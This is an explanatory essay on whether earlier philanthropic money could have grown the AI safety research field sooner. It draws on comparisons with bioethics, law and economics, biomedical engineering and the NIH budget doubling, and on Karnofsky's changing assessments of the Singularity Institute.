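Law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse legal rules, is another inexpensive success. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran several-week economics courses for law professors and raised money for a fellowship that put economists through law school. Sixteen of its 33 fellows got academic posts. The John M. Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other law schools felt pressure to have one too.

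Manne's courses could train people in weeks, rather than the years a doctorate takes, because the students were already professors. Economics gave them a finished set of tools, and almost every branch of law was an unsolved problem. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled "an open field begging for people to do great work", and said he got tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. In 2014 Russell still thought AI safety lacked any framework comparable to economics, so a summer course for computer science professors in 2005 would have had much less to teach.

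### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser also described two fields that hardly grew. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people whom doctors can't save, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by about 2015 companies had preserved only roughly 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is the idea of building almost anything with tiny machines that place atoms one by one. Eric Drexler argued for it in a 1986 book, and small numbers of people have campaigned for it since.

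Advocates of both ideas wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the established scientists closest to them. The attention irritated those scientists, some of whom wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. By one account, which Muehlhauser points out comes from a cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their professional society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

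Donors kept both fields going, so a complete lack of money does not explain their stagnation. Drexler's case also shows that public money can go to other work if it arrives before a field is respectable. The US government launched a national nanotechnology programme at the start of the 2000s but largely left Drexler out, and most of what people now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science. Similarly, a large budget for "AI safety" in those years might have gone to ordinary work on software reliability.

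The simplest explanation for the slow growth is that most scientists doubted either idea would work. Muehlhauser accepted that this might be the full explanation, and was very unsure that better manners would have made a difference.

Of all his cases, these two most resemble AI safety before about 2012. All three had private donors, close ties to transhumanism and few members with standing in the neighbouring science. Unlike the other two, AI safety benefited from progress in its neighbouring science. AI researchers were trying to build more capable machines, and each success made worries about AI safety easier to take seriously, while progress in chemistry did little to make Drexler's assemblers more credible.

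### Biomedical engineering

Biomedical engineering is the strongest example of money helping a young field grow. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers who wanted to work on medical problems had trouble getting grants. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) regarded engineering as the business of the National Science Foundation, which sent medical proposals back to NIH. Most universities also resisted combining engineering and medicine.

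The Whitaker Foundation, which drew on the fortune of an electronics manufacturer, made its first research grant in biomedical engineering in 1976. It spent more than $700 million on the field, including money for new faculty, courses, student internships and 13 buildings. It spent its whole endowment so that it could close in 2006. The United States had 22 biomedical engineering departments in the early 1990s and later had 80.

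The Whitaker Foundation had already been making grants for about fifteen years when there were 22 departments, so the two counts don't compare the field with and without the foundation. The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing* reported that the foundation had raised its yearly budget from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million, and had spent $575 million since 1992. The number of departments nearly quadrupled, roughly matching the more than fourfold rise in the yearly budget.

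The foundation concentrated its funding on people who would soon supervise others. *BME education after Whitaker*, a slide presentation from shortly before the foundation closed, counts more than 1,300 research grants to young faculty and just over 400 fellowships for graduate students. A young professor with a grant could set up a laboratory, win tenure and take students for the next thirty years. Funding young faculty was therefore close to paying for mentors directly, and it worked on a large scale.

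Philanthropy Roundtable, which publishes success stories for donors, credits the Whitaker Foundation with essentially inventing biomedical engineering. The foundation's own slides attribute the field's growth to new technology, better understanding of biology and student interest, as well as to Whitaker. The field was also older than the foundation, since Boston University had opened its department in 1966. Boston University (2001) described a later Whitaker award as one of the largest grants in its history.

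Whitaker could hire from engineering schools full of people with the right training, and nobody thought it eccentric to build a better heart valve. The money settled a dispute over who should pay for the work, whereas in 2005 the funding agencies would have doubted that anyone should fund AI safety.

The table compares average yearly spending, in dollars of the time.

| Field | Period | Average per year | What donors could build on |
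|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | late 1960s to 1970s | $1–2 million | Philosophers and theologians, and demand from government |
| Law and economics | 1985–1989 | $0.9 million | Law professors and a finished body of theory |
| Geriatrics | early 1980s to 2012 | $15 million | A recognised medical specialty |
| Biomedical engineering | 1976–2006 | over $23 million | Engineering and medical schools |
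| AI safety (MIRI and FHI) | 2013–2014 | $2.2 million | About 30 people, few with standing in AI |

Prices rose several-fold between 1970 and 2014, so bioethics had more to spend in real terms than its row in the table shows. Even adjusted for inflation, the foundations gave law and economics slightly less than $2 million a year, about the same as the budgets of MIRI and FHI. Law and economics became part of mainstream legal scholarship with that money because universities were already paying the professors. A budget of this size can change what existing scholars work on, but it can't pay the salaries of a whole new profession.

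### Higher wages instead of more research

Goolsbee (1998) argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that when a government spends more on an existing science, much of the increase goes into pay. Salaries make up most of research spending, and the number of scientists hardly changes in the short run because training takes years. When the government wants more research than the available scientists can do, employers bid against one another to hire them.

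Goolsbee tested this with survey data on the wages of American scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994, which included large swings in defence spending. Federal research money raised the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills the military needed (*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, Forbes ASAP, 1999). Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such rise. This difference makes it less likely that pay was simply rising for all engineers.

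Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the spending produced may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, about 67 to 77% of the estimated effect is real. Higher wages for scientists also make research more expensive for companies that receive no public money, but he acknowledged that they may attract more people into science later. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined all significant changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five major US agencies. They found that more money for non-defence research led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run.

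A donor to AI safety in 2005 would not have faced quite this problem. Goolsbee studied whole professions, but a field of thirty people could have doubled without noticeably affecting the pay of computer scientists. The shortage would have mattered only if very few computer scientists were suitable for the work or willing to do it. Goolsbee's argument applies better to the field since 2020, because donors and AI companies have been competing for a few hundred experienced people.

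### The price of changing subject

Persuading scientists to switch is expensive too. Myers's estimate, that an extra $1 million a year moves a biomedical scientist only slightly, comes from calls for proposals in which NIH set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He measured how closely each call matched the scientists' earlier papers, then looked at who applied. Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, gives the model in this form:

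probability of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money on offer + δ × expected number of rivals

Here α is a constant, and σ, φ and δ measure how strongly each factor affects the decision. The equation has to include rivals because a bigger sum attracts more of them, and leaving them out would make scientists look less interested in money than they are. Comparing σ with φ shows how much more money a call must offer to make up for being further from a scientist's usual work.

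The resulting elasticity is about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding changes a scientist's direction by about 1%. In his LSE article, Myers estimated that a 30% change, a common size in his data, would cost roughly $4 million, far more than any of NIH's usual grants. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

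Two findings are more encouraging for donors. According to the abstract of *The Elasticity of Science*, targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The changes may also last longer than the four to five years Myers reported in 2019, since his 2023 lecture slides describe them as persistent.

These prices could be too high or too low for AI safety. A computer scientist needs much less new equipment to change topics than a biomedical researcher does. Doctoral students give up even less by switching, which is a reason to recruit them rather than professors. But every NIH topic was respectable, so Myers's figures don't include the reputational damage that a computer scientist risked by taking up AI safety in 2005.

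Myers knew of no grant given just to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always pay for results. A year's salary with no obligation except to learn the subject might have suited the few computer scientists who were curious about AI safety before 2015, and would have cost much less than $4 million.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

From 1998 to 2003, the US government doubled the budget of NIH, the main public funder of American biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines the effect on researchers. After adjusting for inflation, the budget had grown by 76%. Growth then almost stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6% less in real terms than in 2004.

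The money rapidly increased the number of postdocs, who have finished a doctorate but work in someone else's laboratory, but barely changed the number of principal investigators, who hold the grants and run the laboratories. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad. NIH also spent more of its new money on larger grants than on additional ones. From 1997 to 2003 the average new research grant grew by 59%, to about $345,000, while the number of new grants rose by 30%.

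Young scientists suffered most when growth stopped. The success rate of first-time applicants fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but no more than 20 to 30% of those in the 2000s could expect to. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen noted that NIH had not used the extra money to reverse this long trend, though they did not blame the doubling for it.

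They explained the trouble with a model that economists normally use for factories and machines:

researchers this year = newcomers + (1 − share who leave) × researchers last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. A donor decides to raise the total to 1,500 in five equal annual steps. In the fifth year the field needs 170 newcomers, 100 to grow and 70 to replace those who leave. In the sixth year it needs only 75. More than half of the entry-level places disappear, even though nobody has cut the budget. Slower growth makes the drop smaller. It also avoids some of the disruption of opening many laboratories at once, which Freeman and Van Reenen assumed would cost more than opening them one at a time.

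They found little clear evidence that the doubling had increased scientific output. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the money, and research can take many years to produce results. Myers summarises a separate study by Azoulay and colleagues, which found that each additional $10 million from NIH led to 2.3 more patents by companies.

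The doubling of NIH's budget is weak evidence about a field as small as AI safety was in 2005. NIH already supported thousands of laboratories, run by senior scientists who wanted more staff and could use the money immediately. AI safety had almost no such laboratories, so the risk was that too few people would be able to use new money. A sudden stop in growth became a serious danger only later, once hundreds of people depended on a few large donors.

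NIH's experience also suggests that long training isn't the only reason senior researchers are scarce. Many of those postdocs had ten years of training and could probably have run a laboratory. They lacked a permanent post and a grant in their own name, both of which cost money. Whitaker had provided this kind of support through research grants to young faculty. A field can therefore spend heavily, train plenty of people and still be short of mentors if its funders pay for assistants but rely on others to fund senior posts.

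## Would earlier money have built the field years sooner?

The claim that earlier money would have built AI safety research years sooner depends on five premises:

1. Capable people would have entered the field if someone had paid them.
2. Someone could have trained them.
3. They would have had useful research to do.
4. Funders could have told good projects from bad ones.
5. The gains would have lasted until 2015 and beyond.

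Each premise can be partly true. For example, a donor in 2005 might have found ten good recruits instead of a hundred, and sped up the field by one year instead of five.

### Recruits and teachers

Some capable people worked on AI safety before it was their job. In May 2015, Paul Christiano was still a doctoral student in the theory of computing at Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano* (2015). Two days after that conversation, Nick Bostrom recommended Christiano's recent AI safety work as something other graduate students could build on, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015).

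The journalist Dylan Matthews recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he met Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris at an effective altruism conference in 2015. Askell was working on a philosophy doctorate and Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. Neither worked on AI safety full time yet. Askell later shaped the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. A job offer a few years earlier might have brought both of them into the field sooner.

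But these people were at that conference a year after Bostrom's book came out. A doctoral student of 2015 was probably still at school in 2005, so a donor then would have had to recruit from an older and much smaller group. Established scientists would have been even harder to attract. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalls that after he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends who worked in AI told him their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it in case they seemed unserious. Higher salaries would not have removed that fear. Even so, the field had only about 30 people in 2015, so ten more would have enlarged it by a third.

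Training them would have been difficult with so few mentors. To get around the shortage, Bostrom suggested choosing smart people who were truly interested, supporting them for two years without telling them what to work on, and then judging their progress. At roughly $75,000 per person a year, about the field's rate before 2015, $10 million would have supported 66 people for two years.

Paying for unsupervised work in 2005 would have worked for someone like Christiano, who needed little guidance, and such people could then have taught others. But it would have wasted much of the money spent on everyone else. Bostrom wanted newcomers to know the existing research and to understand how a superintelligent system might fail, and in 2005 they would have had much less to read. A donor that early would mainly have been searching for a few future mentors.

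### Research before deep learning

Deep learning began to take over AI research only after 2012. Anyone who worked on AI safety before then had to study machines nobody knew how to build, and several people thought this made the work nearly worthless.

Jaan Tallinn and Karnofsky argued about this in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI system down if it behaved abnormally. He admitted that such tools were hard to value when nobody knew how soon anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this was his objection, and compared some of the Singularity Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

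Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, described early research as nearsighted. Someone who spends a decade on a distant risk may choose the wrong risk or approach, or do work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that a field is worth building only shortly before people need it. As an example of starting too early, he imagined people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war. He also argued that useful preparation usually starts from concrete designs, not abstract descriptions.

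Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century, but progress since 2019 has made that look much too long. His rule is still useful with a shorter forecast. At Russell's centre a doctorate took about six years, so training one generation of mentors and then their students takes about twelve. A field that had to be ready by 2025 therefore needed to start by about 2013, and a donor in 2005 would have been only eight years early.

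Some early work also keeps its value when the technology changes. The mathematics of learning goals from behaviour existed before deep learning and became part of Russell's central idea. In AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Christiano said his approach to alignment was likely to be useful even if human-level AI did not resemble the systems of 2019. Trained people are more adaptable than theories, since a researcher who learned machine learning in 2010 could switch to deep learning within a year or two.

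Ord similarly thought early effort should go towards recruiting people, improving skills and choosing a direction, with most research on specific risks coming later. An extra hour of early recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. But he added that the field might need some early research to earn academic credibility, and that a movement would struggle to survive if its ideas stayed abstract for too long. On this view, a donor would have had to fund some research as well as recruitment.

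Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more direct research straight away. Nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive. If it came early, few people would have worked on safety by then, so each of them would matter more. He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of all the work done before the deadline, which makes one more unit of work worth less as the total grows. This gives a way to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the following five decades:

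value of early-AI work ÷ value of later-AI work = relative probability × relative usefulness of work done now × (total work if AI comes later ÷ total work if AI comes early)

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at FHI for estimates. Their median estimate was that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI. The other two medians were 1.5 and 10, and the product of all three is 3.3, so preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as preparing for later AI. The result is fragile because only five people estimated the ratio of total work, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. It still shows that someone could doubt that AI was near and have good reason to start research at once.

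Forethought's more recent *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI is two to ten years away, with direct research most effective towards the short end of that range and funding towards the long end. Applied to the past, this favours a gift in 2015 over one in 2005.

Earlier money would most plausibly have produced useful research in theory, strategy and general training. Money for specific safety techniques in 2005 would probably have bought little that anyone uses now.

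### How the largest future donor judged the field

Karnofsky's attempt to assess the field is the best evidence on whether early funders could have told good projects from bad. In his first verdict (GiveWell, 2010), he believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion. He objected mainly to the Singularity Institute itself, which he did not consider a strong opportunity for a donor.

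Karnofsky (2012) explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute wanted to develop a theory for giving a superintelligent machine "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky put the chance that releasing such a machine would end in disaster above 90%, even if 100 brilliant and experienced people had checked the theory, because nobody could have tested it by experiment.

He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool such as Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user, whereas an agent carries out the action it has chosen. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, as nearly all software did, and complained that the institute assumed it would be an agent. He also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's idea of Friendly goals would turn out to be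 meaningless or irrelevant.

His criticisms of the institute were more practical. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational. They also spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than giving it. He suggested that donors who cared about threats to human survival could put money into a fund for that purpose and wait for better recipients.

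Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director and later the author of Open Philanthropy's study of young fields, read a draft of the critique. He generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was making comprehensive changes. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, the critique became LessWrong's most-upvoted article up to that time, and the institute's staff posted two replies.

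Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published that September, that he now saw AI risk differently. According to the longer account from Open Philanthropy, he thought he had been wrong in 2012 to assume that any important topic has a community of qualified experts. No such experts endorsed the institute's arguments, so he had inferred that they had strong objections they weren't bothering to publish. His best guess was that these objections concerned the difference between tools and agents.

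The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was much like the institute's, but clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. But Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky's friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. The Puerto Rico conference then convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist. He decided that he had learned very little from the experts' silence, because no established field had the relevant expertise.

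Karnofsky judged the organisation better than he judged the subject. The institute's director accepted much of his criticism, and Karnofsky later thought its operations had improved, so his refusal to fund it may have done some good. But he had treated a lack of legitimacy as evidence that the arguments were wrong. Any careful donor without technical training might have done the same, and in the 2000s would have had even fewer experts to ask.

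Donors such as Thiel and Tallinn gave early, which suggests that funders could recognise the field's promise, but Thiel is a doubtful example. Karnofsky had heard him speak at the institute's conferences and suspected that Thiel disagreed with its main argument, because he seemed to want innovation to go faster. Thiel may have given because he liked ambitious technology.

Karnofsky's mistake delayed one donor's money by a few years. Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation in 2011, and by early 2015 Karnofsky was convinced that the risk was real. He then spent most of a year checking whether the new attention and Musk's gift had left anything for another donor to do. Even with perfect judgement, he could have brought this money forward by only about five years.

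The argument about tools also suggests that early theorists could get a broad question right before deep learning and still prepare for the wrong kind of machine. Karnofsky reasoned from the software of 2012, in which programmers could inspect each step and leave out the instruction to act. Deep learning and learning by trial and error later made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that their reasoning would be hard to inspect. Companies now sell AI agents, so the institute's abstract reasoning proved more reliable on this point. But the institute had also assumed that someone could write down an AI's goals precisely, whereas modern systems learn much of their behaviour from training data.

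### How large a head start

Technical headcount grew by about 21% a year in the published fit. At that rate, a field grows about 2.6-fold in five years (1.21⁵). If money had been the only limit and a donor had started this growth five years earlier, the field would have had about 78 people in 2015 instead of 30.

The gain shrinks quickly if the early growth would have been slower. It can be converted into years of later growth:

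years gained = 5 × log(1 + early growth rate) ÷ log(1 + later growth rate)

The table assumes that the field grows at 21% a year from 2015.

| Growth in the five extra years | People in 2015 | Times as large | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21%, the later rate | 78 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 11%, the rough rate for university training alone | 51 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 38 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| None, because entry had to wait for 2015 | 30 | 1.0 | 0 |

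The mentor equation gives growth close to 5% when only one junior in ten becomes a mentor, which seems realistic for a field with few teachers and no agreed problems. The field then grew from 30 people at 35% a year. At that rate, starting with 38 people would have saved only about ten months.

These figures also assume that the additional people would have kept attracting others at the same rate. Cotton-Barratt used this assumption in a second model, in which raising the work done so far by 1% leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. He thought it was probably unrealistic. Much of the growth after 2020 came from outside the field, as companies hired, governments opened institutes and ordinary machine-learning researchers took up the subject. If all of it had come from outside, the 48 additional people in 2015 would have added just 48 people to a technical field of about 600 in 2025,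 an increase of 8%, or five months' growth.

If a gift had brought in 20 people by 2010 and 10% had left each year, 12 would have remained in 2015. If the money had run out and 25% had left each year, only five would have remained. The Hartford and Whitaker foundations each kept giving for about thirty years, and a donor to AI safety in 2005 would have needed similar patience.

A small group can still matter if it is ready when conditions change. In a discussion called *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one participant rejected the title's premise. The participant argued that concern about extinction had become fairly respectable after ChatGPT because people in effective altruism and the rationality movement around LessWrong had spent 20 years laying the groundwork. By then, well-funded organisations could present the case to the public. This is a better argument for early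 money than the growth rates are, since it doesn't require steady growth. It is also harder to check, because Hinton and Bengio might have spoken out without that groundwork.

### Three gifts of $10 million

In 2005 the obvious recipients were the Singularity Institute and FHI. A gift of $10 million spread over ten years would have given them another $1 million a year, almost twice the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget. At $75,000 per person, that would have paid for 13 more people and raised the field's 2015 headcount from 30 to 43. If all 13 had stayed and helped the field grow, the gift would have saved about two years.

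Earlier money would have been limited first by the lack of a sound research direction. The Singularity Institute was only beginning to concentrate on the dangers of AI. Karnofsky recalls that its staff still seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, so they could have spent a large gift on trying. FHI would have been a safer choice. More help for Bostrom might have brought his book out sooner, and the book later did more than any research grant to change Karnofsky's mind. Beckstead (2014), who worked for FHI, wrote in notes on FHI and its Cambridge counterpart that larger amounts of funding could pay for an existing research proposal. But that was nine years later, when the people involved had a much clearer idea of what to study.

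A donor in 2010 could have created doctoral fellowships instead. Open Philanthropy's later fellowship cost about $218,000 per student. At that rate, $10 million would have paid for 46 students, who would have needed 11 or 12 supervisors. Willing supervisors would have run out before the money did. Russell and Abbeel could have taken only about eight students between them, which would have left more than $8 million unspent.

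The donor could have avoided this problem by letting students write ordinary machine-learning theses under any good adviser and bringing them together regularly to discuss safety. The students would not have risked their careers on an unpopular topic, and most would have finished by about 2016, just as deep learning was becoming dominant and Open Philanthropy was looking for people to fund. If a third had later led research groups, as a third of the listed doctoral alumni of Russell's centre did, the field would have gained 15 mentors. This is the most promising of the three gifts, but only if many of the students would have stayed interested in safety through five years of other work.

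By 2012 a donor could have looked for an established professor to lead a centre, and Russell would have been the natural choice. The actual 2016 grant paid his centre about $1.1 million a year, so $10 million would have lasted about nine years at that rate. Students who joined at the start might have finished in 2018 or 2019 instead of 2022 or 2023.

A centre founded in 2012 would have run out of willing colleagues first. Seven other professors joined the real centre, after the book, the open letter and the 2015 grants. In 2012 Russell would have had to persuade them without any of these, and before he had found his central idea. With only Russell, Abbeel and eight students, the centre would have spent about a third of its annual budget on students. Its head start would probably have been closer to two years than four. Even that would have required a professor willing to lead the centre,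 and such professors were scarcer than anything else it needed.

### Paying to change scientists' minds

All three gifts would have achieved more if the donor had also spent money on winning over senior scientists. Offering salaries, fellowships or grants and waiting for people to apply doesn't change the number of professors who consider the subject worth their time. A donor can also pay for meetings, sabbaticals and clear writing, which are cheap and might increase that number.

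Russell's idea of bringing about a dozen researchers together for up to two weeks would have been cheap. Paying twelve researchers $10,000 each, plus $5,000 each for travel and lodging, would have cost $180,000, less than 2% of any of the three gifts. Many of the points in *Superintelligence* were new to AI researchers in 2014, so someone could presumably have explained them several years earlier.

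The Singularity Institute had been trying to do so for years with little success. Karnofsky thought the book's message was similar, so the difference was probably Bostrom's clearer writing and his position at Oxford, along with growing excitement about AI. A donor could have paid for better writing in 2005, but not for the excitement. A private meeting led by someone like Russell seems more likely to have worked by 2010 or 2012, although nobody can say how many of the dozen would have changed their research. Christiano also told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that the arrival of a safety-minded funder might push AI research in a safer direction, so money might help in ways other than paying salaries.

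Early money could also have done harm. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, Karnofsky told MIRI that when he talked with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, they often thought its strategy was bad. With a very large gift at that point, MIRI would have hired people to carry out a plan that three well-informed outsiders doubted, and those people would then have trained others. Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast can lose its core values or collapse.

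The subject's reputation was also at risk. Hanson worried that if many people publicly feared AI long before it was dangerous, the public would learn to dismiss such warnings, even when they were needed. Cotton-Barratt had a similar concern about work that seemed to predict AI soon, but thought it should be possible to guard against this. Quiet spending on students or private meetings would have carried less of this risk than publicity.

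### What people have since said about the missed years

Karnofsky's 2016 account is the closest thing to a public expression of regret from a major funder. He wrote, "Next time a cause this potentially promising emerges, I hope to recognize it faster." He resolved to spend more time on ideas that sounded strange, and to stop treating a lack of expert support as proof that an argument was wrong. But he did not think he had been careless. He thought he had understood the arguments and discussed them at length, and had needed new evidence to change his mind. He acknowledged that some people had educated themselves better in a comparable amount of time.

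Matthews describes a similar error. After the 2015 conference, he argued in Vox that speculation about AI was distracting effective altruists from poverty and animal welfare. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding. Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he was a public sceptic before he joined. His account adds to the evidence that the field's low standing discouraged outsiders who might otherwise have helped it.

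Hanson has not joined them. In 2022 he restated his case in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on Overcoming Bias, complaining that others had not engaged with him for years and that advocates could get far more resources than sceptics. The imbalance is real, so agreement among people funded by the field's donors is weak evidence that the money should have come sooner.

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj replied to Matthews that being right early may have made things worse. The field's history offers some support for this. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor, and some of the people who worried about AI early on went on to found Anthropic. If more money in 2005 had also brought powerful AI forward by a year or two, safety researchers would have lost part of their head start.
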